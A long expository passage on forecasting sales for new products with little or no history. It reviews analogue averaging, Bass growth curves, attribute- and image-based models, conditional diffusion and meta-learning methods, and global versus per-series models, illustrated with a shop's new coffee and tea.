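The shop's coffee goes on sale tomorrow, and the shop needs a forecast for its first four weeks. It has the coffee's static attributes $s_i$ and the inputs known in advance, $x_{i,t}$, such as planned prices. Janssens and colleagues write a forecast with no history as

$$(\hat y_{i,1},\dots,\hat y_{i,H}) = f(x_{i,1:H},\, s_i).$$

Once $k$ windows of $H$ steps have passed, past sales become a further input:

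$$(\hat y_{i,kH+1},\dots,\hat y_{i,(k+1)H}) = f(y_{i,1:kH},\, x_{i,1:(k+1)H},\, s_i).$$

The same $f$ makes both forecasts, so it has to accept a history of any length, including none. Before a product launches, all of $f$'s information about sales comes from other products.

### Where the usual models break down

A shop launching a new coffee can't fit a per-series model to the coffee's sales, because with no observations every parameter value fits equally well. A global model that uses only lags (past values of the series) has no input. Replacing the missing lags with zeros, as DeepAR does, works only if the training data include product launches padded in the same way.

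Some global networks give each training series an identity code, a short list of learned numbers that stores what is peculiar to that series. Training adjusts a code only when its series appears in the training data. The coffee has not appeared, so its code still has its arbitrary starting values, and these will partly determine the forecast. Janssens and colleagues cut the code to a single number so that their network could not use it to memorise series.

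Many global models also can't set the scale of a new series, because they divide each series by its own average, forecast in relative units and then multiply by that average. Such a model may correctly predict that the coffee will sell 10% less in its second week than in its first, but without an average, second-week sales could be 13 packets or 1,300. The forecaster must either train on unscaled sales or predict the scale from the attributes.

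### Averaging earlier launches

Forecasting by analogy uses the early sales of similar products. The forecaster picks the products whose attributes are closest to the new product's, lines up their sales by weeks since launch, and averages them. As an example with invented figures, suppose the shop has launched three other coffees.

| Earlier launch | Weekly sales, weeks 1 to 4 | Level (average) | Shape (sales divided by level) |
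|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso blend | 60, 45, 40, 35 | 45 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.89, 0.78 |
| Decaffeinated | 12, 10, 9, 9 | 10 | 1.20, 1.00, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Hazelnut | 16, 20, 14, 10 | 15 | 1.07, 1.33, 0.93, 0.67 |

Averaging the raw sales gives 29, 25, 21 and 18 packets, or 93 in total, and the espresso blend accounts for almost two thirds of that. The shop can instead set the level separately, using whatever best predicts the new coffee's sales volume. If the coffee is an expensive speciality with little shelf space, the shop might expect a level of 12 packets a week. Multiplying this level by the average shape of all three launches (1.20, 1.11, 0.91 and 0.78) gives a forecast of 14.4, 13.3, 10.9 and 9.4 packets, or 48 in total.

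Similar products can differ greatly in level. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *RAID*, give the example of two Amazon smart speakers, the Echo Dot and its children's edition, whose descriptions are nearly identical but whose weekly volumes differ 112-fold. Their method therefore averages standardised curves from similar products and uses a small network to predict the new product's mean and spread from its description. Standardising keeps a bestseller from dominating the average, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted level is accurate. If two descriptions are almost the same, the network will predict similar levels unless it has learned to respond to the few words that differ.

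*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of analogies: the criteria for choosing them are unclear, records of failed products are often missing, and a truly new product may have no credible analogue. Interest before release can supply some of the missing information about level. In *Analogy-based life cycle forecasts with pre-release buzz*, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2025) link online search traffic before a launch to the product's market potential, though they find that its explanatory power varies across product generations. Their earlier paper on video games, *Predictive competitive intelligence with prerelease online search traffic*, reports that search data raised accuracy by more than 18% over models using only a firm's own sales data and product characteristics. People search for a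 large game by name months before its release, but they probably don't do this for a shop's new coffee.

### Growth curves with borrowed parameters

A growth curve replaces the average of past launches with a formula. The best known is the Bass model of 1969, which describes how a fixed group of potential buyers takes up a new product. Let $F(t)$ be the share of eventual buyers who have adopted the product by time $t$, and $f(t)$ the rate at which that share grows. In the form given in *Marketing Percolation*, a study of how products spread, the model is

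$$\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)} = p + qF(t).$$

The left side is the rate of adoption among people who have not yet adopted. *Forecasting* describes $p$ as the effect of innovators, who buy without waiting for others, and $q$ as the effect of imitators, who respond to earlier buyers. A third parameter, $m$, is the total number of eventual buyers, and new adoptions at time $t$ are $m f(t)$. When $q > p$, new adoptions peak at $t = \ln(q/p)/(p+q)$.

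The model describes first purchases. For the coffee, it could forecast how many customers try it, and the shop would need another estimate of how often they buy it again. Suppose 400 customers will eventually try it, with $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.3$ per week. A weekly approximation gives

$$\text{new triers} = \left(p + q\,\frac{N}{m}\right)(m - N),$$

where $N$ is the number who have tried it so far. The first four weeks bring about 8, 10, 13 and 16 new customers.

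Now suppose that $m = 800$ and $p = 0.01$. The first four weeks bring about 8, 10, 13 and 17 new customers, so the shop would have 47 customers in the first case and 48 in the second. It could not tell the two cases apart, although the second market is twice as large. Adoption peaks after about eight weeks at 34 new customers a week in the first case, and after about eleven weeks at 64 in the second. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) traces the difficulty to the product $pm$, which sets the early growth rate, while forecasters usually want to know $m$, the number of eventual buyers.

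Forecasters therefore borrow at least some of the parameters. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) builds a joint prior distribution for $p$, $q$ and $m$ from published estimates for earlier products, or from expert judgement where there are none. It draws many parameter sets from this prior, simulates an adoption path from each, and updates the distribution as adoption data arrive. Vartanova and colleagues describe how Lee and co-authors (2014) fitted Bass curves to a set of products and then regressed the parameters on expert ratings of each product and its market. Both approaches can produce a forecast before launch, but they assume that adoption rises to one peak and then falls, which is restrictive for a product whose sales depend on promotions or a sudden burst of attention.

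### Learning from attributes, text and images

A global model can learn directly how attributes relate to sales. It can learn a code for each attribute value, such as "coffee", "organic" or "250 g", instead of one for each product. The new coffee then has trained codes for all its attributes, even if no earlier product had that exact combination. A category the shop has never sold would still have an untrained code. Text encoders, which are networks trained in advance on large amounts of writing, reduce this problem by converting any description into numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. Image encoders do the same for pictures.

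Vartanova and colleagues tested how well a technology's attributes predict its level of ownership. They asked 678 US adults which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned and how people in general would rate them. A regression on perceived usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use, social influence and the technology's age predicted the ownership share of held-out technologies with an average error of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for age alone. With ratings from the language models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the errors fell to 7.1 and 7.5 points. But the models rated the technologies in 2026, and all of them had reached the market between 2002 and 2018, so the ratings may partly reflect information about which ones succeeded. The attributes did no better than a forecast of no change at predicting how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025.

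Fashion is a harder test, with weekly sales and real launches. Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues (2021) released VISUELLE, a data set of 5,577 products from the Italian company Nunalie, in *Well Googled is Half Done*. They trained on 5,080 products and forecast the first six weeks of sales for the 497 most recent ones. The company did not discount or restock during those weeks, and no product sold out, so the sales should reflect demand. The table gives the WAPE, which is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of total sales.

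| Method | Inputs | WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 most similar products | category, colour, fabric | 59.8 |
| Average of 11 most similar products | image | 62.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | attributes, image | 64.1 |
| Recurrent network, iterated | attributes, image, search trends | 59.0 |
| Transformer, whole horizon at once | attributes, image, search trends | 55.2 |
| Same transformer, iterated | attributes, image, search trends | 59.6 |
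| Same transformer | image only | 56.4 |
| Same transformer | attributes only | 62.6 |

The transformer's advantage depends on the images. With text attributes alone, it did worse than averaging the series of the products with the most similar attributes. Forecasting one step at a time also made it less accurate, because before a launch every past value in its input is itself a prediction.

*New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (2025), a survey of later work on the same data, lists a best WAPE of 52.3, from a method that searches the web for images of past fashions and measures how closely the new garment resembles what was popular. Several years of increasingly elaborate models thus cut the error by about an eighth from the neighbour average. Two practitioners reported a similar result in their PyCon DE talk *Tackling the Cold Start Challenge in Demand Forecasting* (2024). A deep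 network did best on VISUELLE, but only by a small margin over simple averages, such as the average for each category and week since launch. Boosted trees did not beat those averages.

Boosted trees did much better in tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, who hid all history for held-out items in nine collections, including groceries, online shops, job demand and Wikipedia traffic. RAID had the lowest symmetric percentage error on six collections and boosted trees on the other three. On a scale from 0 to 2, errors ranged from 0.65 to 1.35 for RAID, from 0.78 to 1.42 for the trees, and from 1.74 to 1.91 for predicting the global mean. Attributes clearly helped, but the errors remained large. Replacing RAID's similar products with random ones in three collections raised the error by 8% and 11% in two and lowered it by about 1% in the third, so a good choice of analogues does not always matter.

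Arunkumar and colleagues also asked eight language models to forecast sales from a product's title, description and category. On Amazon electronics, the forecasts they report in detail were 67 to 174 times too high. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current, but the main obstacle was missing information, since a description rarely indicates how much a product sells. Adding the weekly sales of the five most similar products to Gemini's prompt lowered its median forecast to 0.46 times actual sales, and its forecasts became flat lines at roughly the right level.

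### Generating whole life cycles

*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CDLF, a forecasting model that combines attributes, analogues and early sales. "Diffusion" here refers to machine-learning models that generate data by gradually removing noise, not to the spread of products in the Bass model.

1. It finds the earlier products whose attributes are closest to the new one's.
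2. A recurrent network compresses each of their sales curves into a list of numbers. Another network combines these lists, taking account of how similar each product is.
3. The result and the new product's own attributes set the starting state, $h_0$.
4. To generate the first week, CDLF draws random noise and removes it in stages, guided by $h_0$, until a sales figure remains.
5. It updates the state with that figure and generates the next week. Repeating the whole process gives many possible life cycles.

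Once real sales arrive, they replace the generated values in the last step, with no retraining. To train the model, Zhou and colleagues add noise $\epsilon$ to actual sales $x_t$ and have a network $s_\theta$ estimate the noise by minimising

$$\left\| s_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon,\; h_{t-1},\; n\right) - \epsilon \right\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the noise stage and $\bar\alpha_n$ sets how much of the original signal remains.

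The test of CDLF used weekly orders for 86 Intel processors, with records of up to 187 weeks. The attributes were generation, number of cores, clock speed and average price. The table gives the mean absolute error and, in brackets, the quantile error averaged over 99 levels, both in the paper's units.

| Method | 1 to 8 weeks ahead | 9 to 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bass model | 30.8 (27.1) | 35.1 (32.0) |
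| Bayesian nonparametric model | 26.8 (21.6) | 33.8 (29.4) |
| Quantile regression forest | 21.0 (17.5) | 27.0 (23.8) |
| TiGo-ETS, an ensemble of earlier life-cycle curves | 17.2 (13.7) | 23.6 (19.0) |
| CDLF | 14.5 (10.2) | 20.0 (15.1) |

CDLF's absolute error was about 15% lower than that of TiGo-ETS, and its quantile error was 21% to 26% lower. The Bass model did worst, which suggests that a single smooth curve fits these products poorly.

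These figures come from rolling forecasts, which use more of the product's own orders as the weeks pass, so they do not isolate the forecast made before launch. Zhou and colleagues also divided each processor's orders by the highest weekly figure observed for that processor. This maximum largely determines the level of the series, but nobody knows it at launch. A firm using the method would have to predict it separately, and the error in that prediction would add to the errors in the table.

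Their other test used daily "likes" for language models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It covered 24 episodes in which one of 12 model repositories stayed on the site's trending list for at least ten days. Given five days of data, CDLF forecast the next five with an error of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.45 for TiGo-ETS and 0.58 for Bass. Leaving out the analogues raised CDLF's error by 13%, and leaving out the attributes raised it by 5%. This is again evidence about short histories, and the sample is small and includes only repositories that had already attracted attention.

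The paper also proves that, under certain stability conditions, CDLF's errors stay bounded as it feeds its own output back in. The worst error over the horizon is at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times a sum of the one-step errors and the error in the starting state, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the model passes errors forward. That factor is 2 for $\kappa = 0.5$ and 5 for $\kappa = 0.8$. The bound applies to the distance from the best model of the same design, whose own forecasts may be far from actual sales.

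### Training a network to adapt

CDLF updates its state as new sales arrive. Janssens and colleagues instead used temporal model-agnostic meta-learning (TMAML), which trains a network to improve after a few more training steps on a new series. They applied it to the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which accepts static attributes and a history of any length.

Suppose the shop wants forecasts for products with two four-week windows of history. TMAML takes twelve consecutive weeks from an established product and proceeds in two loops.

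In the inner loop, the network uses weeks 1 to 4 to forecast weeks 5 to 8. A copy of its parameters $\theta$ takes ten gradient steps to reduce the error, each of the form

$$\theta_{\text{task}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{task}} - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{inner}}(\theta_{\text{task}}).$$

In the outer loop, the adapted copy uses weeks 1 to 8 to forecast weeks 9 to 12. TMAML averages this error over a batch of $B$ different products and uses its gradient to change the original parameters:

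$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L_{\text{outer}}^{(i)}\!\left(\theta_{\text{task}}^{(i)}\right).$$

The gradient omits the inner steps' dependence on $\theta$ to save computation. Training optimises the starting parameters for forecasts made after ten steps of adaptation, whereas ordinary training optimises them for forecasts made without adaptation. When a new product has two windows of sales, the shop runs the inner loop on them before forecasting. When the product has no history, the shop skips the inner loop and forecasts with the starting parameters.

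Janssens and colleagues compared TMAML with the same network trained in the ordinary way and with the naive forecast described earlier, which repeats past quantiles at every step. Both networks got ten adaptation steps on each test series. The data were daily sales from one store of the Ecuadorian retailer Favorita, daily sales of products in California from the M5 competition, and hourly electricity use. For each retail dataset, they trained on only 50 series and forecast the next 28 days of 1,000 others. For electricity, they trained on only 20 series and forecast the next 24 hours of 200 others. The table shows which differences in weighted quantile loss were statistically significant.

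| Collection | Windows of history | TMAML against ordinary training | TMAML against naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | 0 to 3 | better at all four | tie at 0, worse at 1, 2 and 3 |
| M5 | 0 to 3 | better at 0, 2 and 3, tie at 1 | better at 0 and 3, ties at 1 and 2 |
| Electricity | 0 to 7 | better at 0, 1, 2 and 6, ties at 4, 5 and 7, worse at 3 | worse at 1, ties at the other seven |

TMAML did better than ordinary training in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in one. On Favorita, its loss was 25% to 41% lower. Three of the 11 wins came with no history, where there is no inner loop and so no training for adaptation. Those wins must come from other differences between the two procedures, such as learning rates, the stopping rule or drawing each batch from different series. These differences may also explain some of the advantage at longer histories.

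TMAML did better than the naive forecast in two comparisons, worse in four and about the same in ten. Both wins were on M5, by 7.4% with no history and 1.3% with three windows. Its predicted quantiles were better calibrated than the naive ones on M5 and, once there was some history, on Favorita. A 0.9 quantile is well calibrated if about 90% of outcomes fall below it. A shop that sets safety stock from such quantiles might value better calibration even where the overall loss is no lower.

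The small training sets probably explain much of the weak result. A network can learn a weekly cycle from the thousands of windows in fifty long series, but those series give it only fifty examples of how attributes relate to level. Some product categories may have one example or none. Under the earlier bound for unseen series, even the shop's three-coefficient regression would have a margin of 1.17 after training on 50 products, compared with 0.37 after training on 498, and this network is far larger. The naive forecast needs no training, because 28 days of a product's own sales give a fair estimate of its level and spread.

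Janssens and colleagues kept the training sets small to imitate a firm with little data. But they tuned both networks on 500 further series for each retail collection, ten times as many as they trained on, and a firm that had those series would presumably train on most of them. They did not vary the number of training series, so the study can't show how many a network needs to beat the naive forecast. They also suggest that Favorita's range may be too diverse for one product's data to help forecast another's, and note that the attributes were sparse. Electricity's only attribute was the identity code. Each network was trained once per setting, so the significance tests do not account for differences between training runs.

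The histories were also artificial, because the study shortened existing series instead of using actual launches. The speakers at PyCon DE warn that such tests leave out the effects of the advertising and curiosity that accompany a real launch. They recommend using the actual first weeks of older products wherever a firm has recorded enough launches.

### What the first sales should change

The forecast based on the analogues was 14.4 packets for the new coffee's first week. If it sells 26, the shop should raise the forecasts for the following weeks by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimated sales level was and how noisy weekly sales are.

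It is convenient to work with logarithms, because levels differ by ratios. Suppose the predicted level of 12 is typically right to within a factor of two, a standard deviation of 0.69 in logs, and weekly sales vary by about 25% around their expected value. The mixture formula then gives the first week a weight of

$$w = \frac{0.69^2}{0.69^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.88.$$

Sales were 1.81 times the forecast, so the estimated level rises by a factor of $1.81^{0.88} = 1.69$, to about 20 packets a week. The forecasts for the next three weeks rise from 13.3, 10.9 and 9.4 to 22.5, 18.4 and 15.8. The estimated level now depends mostly on that one week of sales, while the shape still comes entirely from other series.

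The three earlier launches show why that is reasonable. The logs of their levels have a variance of 0.61, and weekly noise would account for only about 0.02 of it, so the products clearly differ in level. The launches give no evidence that the products' true shapes differ. Sales in week two were 0.75, 0.83 and 1.25 times those in week one, and the logs of these ratios have a variance of 0.07, whereas noise of 25% in each week would alone produce a variance of 0.125. The shop therefore has no reason to move the coffee's shape away from the average after a week or two, and it would need even longer to learn a yearly pattern.

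This also helps explain the Favorita results, where the naive forecast performed best with one to three windows of history. That forecast has a level and a spread but no shape, yet it beat a network that could have used the days of the week and promotions. Janssens and colleagues did not rescale the series, so the network had to learn level and pattern together. They list this among the likely reasons for the network's performance.

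Learning the level first works when products share a shape. It can fail with growth curves, where early sales depend on both $p$ and the size of the market. If the shop is confident that $p = 0.02$, eight new customers in the first week imply a market of 400. If $p$ could equally be 0.01, the market could also be 800, and four weeks of data hardly narrow the range. This uncertainty matters little for the next four-week order but a lot for a contract for a year's supply of beans.

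## Experiments comparing models trained on one collection with per-series models

Six weeks of sales are in principle enough to fit a separate model for the green tea, so the shop has to choose between that and a model trained on its whole range. Many experiments have compared the two approaches, but few have tested them on series as short as the tea's. Most use a global model to forecast later values of the same series it was trained on, and those series often have years of history.

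### What a fair cold-start test needs

A shop that wants to know how well its pooled regression forecasts new products can split its records both by product and by date.

| | Weeks in the training data | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the training data | fit to the training data | forecasts for established products |
| Products left out | forecasts for new products in weeks already covered | forecasts for new products |

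Only the last cell corresponds to a product launch. Forecasts for left-out products can look better than they should when the training data cover the same weeks, because products on sale at the same time share shocks. Suppose a heatwave cut sales of all hot drinks by 20% in week 130. A model that takes the date as an input can learn this from the training products and apply it to a left-out tea, although nobody knew about the heatwave when the shop ordered stock for that week.

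The shop can avoid this leak by training on 398 products up to week 120, giving the model only weeks 115 to 120 of the other 100 products, and scoring its forecasts for weeks 121 to 124. Any rescaling, tuning or grouping of the left-out products must also use only those six weeks. Because of the shared shocks, the shop should repeat the test from several starting weeks. It should also score rules that need no fitting, such as the last value, the six-week mean, the average for the product's category and, for products that rarely sell, a forecast of zero.

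Few experiments hold out whole series, though the VISUELLE and TMAML experiments described earlier did. All the comparisons below held out only later dates, so the global models had trained on earlier values of the series they forecast. This probably matters little for a model like the shop's regression, because each established product supplies about 0.2% of the training rows and leaving one out would hardly change its three coefficients. It matters more for models that learn separate parameters or an identity code for each series, because a new series has neither.

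### Simulated series with known dynamics

Real collections differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one method forecasts better than another. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara therefore simulated their data from five processes.

| Process | How the next value arises | Short series | Long series | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | linear combination of the last three values, plus noise | 18 | 180 | 3 |
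| Seasonal | multiple of the value 12 steps earlier, plus noise | 24 | 240 | 3 |
| Logistic map | chaotic model of population growth, plus noise | 60 | 600 | 12 |
| Threshold | linear rule that switches when an earlier value crosses a threshold | 60 | 240 | 12 |
| Mackey–Glass | delay equation first used for white blood cell counts | 60 | 240 | 12 |

For each process, they generated 100 short series with the same coefficients, 100 long series with the same coefficients, and 100 long series that each had different coefficients. They also generated one very long series with as many observations as the 100 short ones combined. They simulated each case 1,000 times for the first three processes and 100 times for the other two.

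The global models were a recurrent network, a feedforward network, a pooled linear regression and boosted trees. Boosted trees sum the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The per-series models were linear autoregressions and, for the threshold process, a threshold model. The linear and threshold models iterated one-step predictions, while the boosted trees used a separate model for each forecast step, so some of the differences may come from the forecasting strategy rather than from pooling.

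The next table gives the symmetric percentage errors, using each model's best number of lags.

| Process | Series | Recurrent network | Boosted trees | Pooled regression | Best per-series model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | short, same | 18.12 | 19.25 | 17.71 | 18.79 |
| AR(3) | long, different | 20.88 | 21.85 | 21.72 | 19.93 |
| Seasonal | short, same | 4.90 | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.90 |
| Seasonal | long, different | 22.15 | 22.84 | 22.02 | 21.20 |
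| Logistic map | short, same | 49.21 | 50.43 | 53.37 | 57.67 |
| Logistic map | long, different | 27.54 | 27.45 | 27.63 | 27.56 |
| Threshold | short, same | 20.57 | 21.09 | 21.21 | 22.26 |
| Threshold | long, different | 25.93 | 25.82 | 26.67 | 27.16 |
| Mackey–Glass | short, same | 1.47 | 0.89 | 7.13 | 9.22 |
| Mackey–Glass | long, different | 6.76 | 9.59 | 11.95 | 10.87 |

On short series with the same coefficients, the recurrent network beat the best per-series model on four processes and tied with it on the seasonal one. The boosted trees beat it on the three nonlinear processes but lost on the two linear ones. On long series with different coefficients, the network and the trees both lost to per-series models on the linear processes, beat them on the threshold and Mackey–Glass processes, and did about as well on the logistic map.

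On long series with the same coefficients, the per-series models almost caught up with the global models when the process was linear. On the AR(3) process, the best per-series model had an error of 21.17, compared with 21.07 for the pooled regression. On the seasonal process, the per-series model with the correct form had the lowest error by a small margin, at 13.18, while the recurrent network had an error of 14.03. The nonlinear global models remained the most accurate on the other three processes.

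In the AR(3) experiments, pooling also removed almost nine tenths of the increase in error caused by short records. A three-lag model fitted to one series of 1,800 observations had an error of 17.47. When Hewamalage and colleagues cut the same data into 100 series of 18 observations and fitted a model to each, the error rose to 19.53. Pooling the short series reduced it to 17.71.

Among the per-series models for those short series, models with two lags did better than models with the correct three (18.79 against 19.53), and models with ten lags did far worse (32.92). These results reflect the trade-off between parameters and observations described earlier. With only a few series to pool, the two-lag per-series model was the best method, but the pooled regression overtook it as the collection grew. A shop with a handful of products may therefore do better with a very small model for each product.

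The study's conclusion that complex global models do well on short, heterogeneous series rests on less evidence. The heterogeneous results in the table are for the longest series tested. On shorter AR(3) series with different coefficients, the recurrent networks beat a per-series model with ten lags, but that is far too many lags for series that short. The homogeneous and heterogeneous series also differ in more than whether their coefficients vary. In the seasonal process, the shared coefficient was 0.85, while the varying ones lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so many of the heterogeneous series had almost no seasonality.

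In another experiment, Hewamalage and colleagues mixed series from four versions of the logistic map and gave the global models a label identifying each series' version. The label reduced the recurrent network's error from 38.27 to 36.68 and the boosted trees' error from 37.39 to 37.05. The pooled regression's error stayed at 38.89, as expected, because a label in a linear model shifts the forecast up or down but doesn't change the lag coefficients. A product category might serve as such a label for a new product if products in the same category follow similar dynamics.

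The recurrent network was also slow. On one data set of 100 threshold series, it took three hours to tune, train and test, compared with ten seconds for the boosted trees and under a second for the pooled regression.

In the simulations with shared coefficients, the results should carry over to a new series from the same process.

### The M4 winner and its per-series parameters

The M4 competition of 2018 tested forecasting methods on real series from many domains. The three most accurate entries all used information from many series, as Mścisz (2026) notes in *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series*. The winner was the hybrid model mentioned at the start, which Slawek Smyl (2020) describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting*.

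For a monthly series $i$, the smoothing part tracks a level $l_t$ and seasonal factors $s_t$:

$$l_t = \alpha_i \frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha_i)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \gamma_i \frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\gamma_i)\,s_t.$$

The network reads the recent values after division by the level and the seasonal factors, and predicts how the series will move relative to its level. If $r_h$ is its output for step $h$, the forecast is

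$$\hat y_{T+h} = l_T \, s_{T+h} \, e^{r_h}.$$

Each series has its own $\alpha_i$, $\gamma_i$ and twelve starting seasonal factors. Training adjusts these 14 numbers together with the shared network weights.

An ordinary global model can forecast a new series as soon as it has enough inputs, but this one first needs values for the new series' own parameters. For the green tea, with weekly data and a yearly season, the shop would have to estimate 54 parameters from six observations. It could borrow the seasonal factors from other teas and estimate only the level from the green tea's own sales, but that would remove most of what makes the model specific to that series. Even this would not work for the coffee, which has no level. The competition did not test such cases, because its shortest monthly series had 42 observations.

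Smyl also trained several networks as specialists. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Give each network a random half of the series to train on.
2. Measure every network's error on a validation period at the end of each series.
3. Reassign each series to the networks that forecast it best (Godahewa and colleagues use two), and train again.
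4. Stop when the average validation error starts to rise, and average the forecasts of each series' best networks.

A six-week-old product has little data to spare for a validation period, so its assignment to specialists would be close to random.

In *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) examined whether the benefit of learning across series depended on Smyl's hybrid design. They trained several neural networks across the monthly M4 series and found that these could be more accurate than models fitted to each series separately, provided the training strategy suited a large and varied collection. Because they used the same monthly series, their results also provide little evidence about very short records.

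In *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues (2018) used a shared network to turn each series' known inputs into the parameters of a small trend-and-season model for that series. The observed values then determine only the current level and seasonal pattern, so a new series needs no separate parameter fitting. They trained on two, three and four weeks of hourly electricity and traffic data and forecast the following week. Their model had lower errors than per-series ARIMA and exponential smoothing at each training length, and its errors hardly changed with the length.

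Two weeks of hourly data contain 336 observations, which cover 14 daily cycles but only two weekly ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharing a model across series helps when a seasonal pattern has appeared only twice in a series, but it does not show whether sharing helps when a series has only six observations.

### Grouping series and averaging forecasts

Godahewa and colleagues compared several ways of adapting global models to groups of series. One was to cluster the series and train a global model on each cluster. They clustered the series either by features such as trend and autocorrelation, or by a distance measure that allows one series to be stretched in time to match another. Because any single grouping may be poor, they repeated this with different numbers of clusters and averaged the forecasts. They also averaged a global model's forecast with those of per-series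 methods, usually exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

The table shows some of their results as symmetric percentage errors. The clustered networks used the distance-based groups, and the last column averages one unclustered network with two per-series methods.

| Collection | Shortest series | Best per-series method | Recurrent network | Clustered networks | Network and per-series average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
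| M3, monthly | 48 | 14.14 | 14.82 | 14.14 | 13.54 |
| M4, monthly | 42 | 13.08 | 14.21 | 13.48 | 12.73 |
| CIF 2016, monthly | 22 | 11.70 | 11.47 | 11.10 | 11.25 |
| Household electricity, half-hourly | 1,488 | 36.20 | 34.96 | 34.79 | 34.75 |
| Household electricity, monthly | 38 | 26.49 | 26.76 | 25.64 | 23.75 |
| Wikipedia traffic, daily | 550 | 47.96 | 46.52 | 46.99 | 48.07 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 22 | 15.07 | 15.99 | 16.46 | 14.26 |
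| Hospital products, monthly | 72 | 17.46 | 19.80 | 19.40 | 17.36 |

The plain recurrent network beat the best per-series method on only three of the eight collections. Clustering improved the network on six. The simple average of the two approaches beat the best per-series method on seven collections and the plain network on seven. Clustering added little to this average. On M4, for example, replacing the plain network in the average with clustered ones lowered the error from 12.73 to 12.57, but on tourism it raised the error from 14.26 to 14.35.

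Similarity within the clusters mattered in these tests. On the monthly M4 series, a single pooled regression had an error of 13.77. Averaging over random groupings lowered this only to 13.73, while groupings by distance lowered it to 12.87. Added complexity alone evidently achieved little here, although Montero-Manso and Hyndman had attributed the benefit of random groups to it.

The exception was Wikipedia traffic, where the plain network did better than either the clustered version or the average. Godahewa and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the series. The pooled regression failed badly on the same collection, with an error of 131.9. It forecast the 59 days by iterating one-step predictions, so compounding errors may partly explain the failure.

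Clustering by features is hard to apply to a new product. With six observations, an estimate of autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.4, so the tea's assigned cluster would depend largely on chance. The shop would do better to group products by category, which it knows before the first sale. Averaging is easier, and an identity for squared errors shows why it helps. If $\bar f$ is the average of $M$ forecasts $f_j$, then

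$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(f_j - \bar f)^2.$$

Suppose a global model forecasts that a shop will sell 17 packets of tea, a per-series model forecasts 13, and the shop sells 16. The squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. Each forecast differs from their average, 15, by 2. Subtracting the square of that difference, 4, from the mean squared error gives 1, which is the squared error of the average forecast. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean of the two models' squared errors, but it can be larger than that of the better model.

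Equal weights therefore suit a new product only after the per-series forecast has become reasonably good. In the earlier example with means, the pooled estimate had an expected squared error of 1 and the product's own mean had one of $9/n$ after $n$ weeks. The error of a simple average of the two is a quarter of their sum:

| Weeks of sales | Pooled mean | Simple average | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
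| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one week, an equal-weight average of the pooled and per-series estimates is much worse than the pooled estimate alone. By week six, it is nearly as good as the best mixture. A per-series ARIMA model has more parameters to estimate than a mean, so the shop would have to wait longer before giving it equal weight.

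### Retail and factory demand

The M5 competition of 2020 used daily sales of about 3,000 Walmart products in different locations. The data had 30,490 series at the most detailed level, and 42,840 including totals for stores, departments and regions. Mścisz reports that all of the top 50 entries used models trained across series, and that most of the leading ones used LightGBM, a program for fitting boosted trees.

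The competition's results are strong evidence for global models in retail, although they are now six years old and the size of the improvement depends on the level of detail. The winning entry improved on Croston's method, a per-series method for products that sell irregularly, by 77.9% for total sales but by less than 10% for the most detailed series. The shop's tea sales are much more like those erratic, detailed series than like total sales. The organisers also thought that the close relationships between the series may have helped the global models.

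A study of another retailer reached the opposite result. As Mścisz summarises it, Spiliotis and co-authors (2022) trained seven machine-learning methods both globally and per series on daily sales of 3,300 products from a Greek retailer. The global versions were less accurate for every method except neural networks, and per-series boosted trees did best overall. Most products sold fairly regularly, but on the 710 that did not, a simple variant of Croston's method did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best per-series trees.

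In a Leiden bachelor's thesis from July 2026, Mścisz compared a LightGBM model trained globally with LightGBM models trained separately for each product, using weekly shipments from a label manufacturer. On average, 91% of the weeks in a series had no shipments. At the first of three starting dates, the training records were 53 to 87 weeks long, and the models forecast the next 13 weeks. Mścisz also tested methods designed for irregular demand. The best of these, TSB, smooths the probability of a sale and the size of a sale separately.

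The table gives averages over the three dates. The first score is a squared-error measure that gives more weight to products with larger volumes. The last is the absolute error in each product's 13-week total, as a share of total demand.

| Method | Weekly error, weighted by volume | MASE | Error in 13-week totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every week | 0.247 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Global LightGBM | 0.259 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
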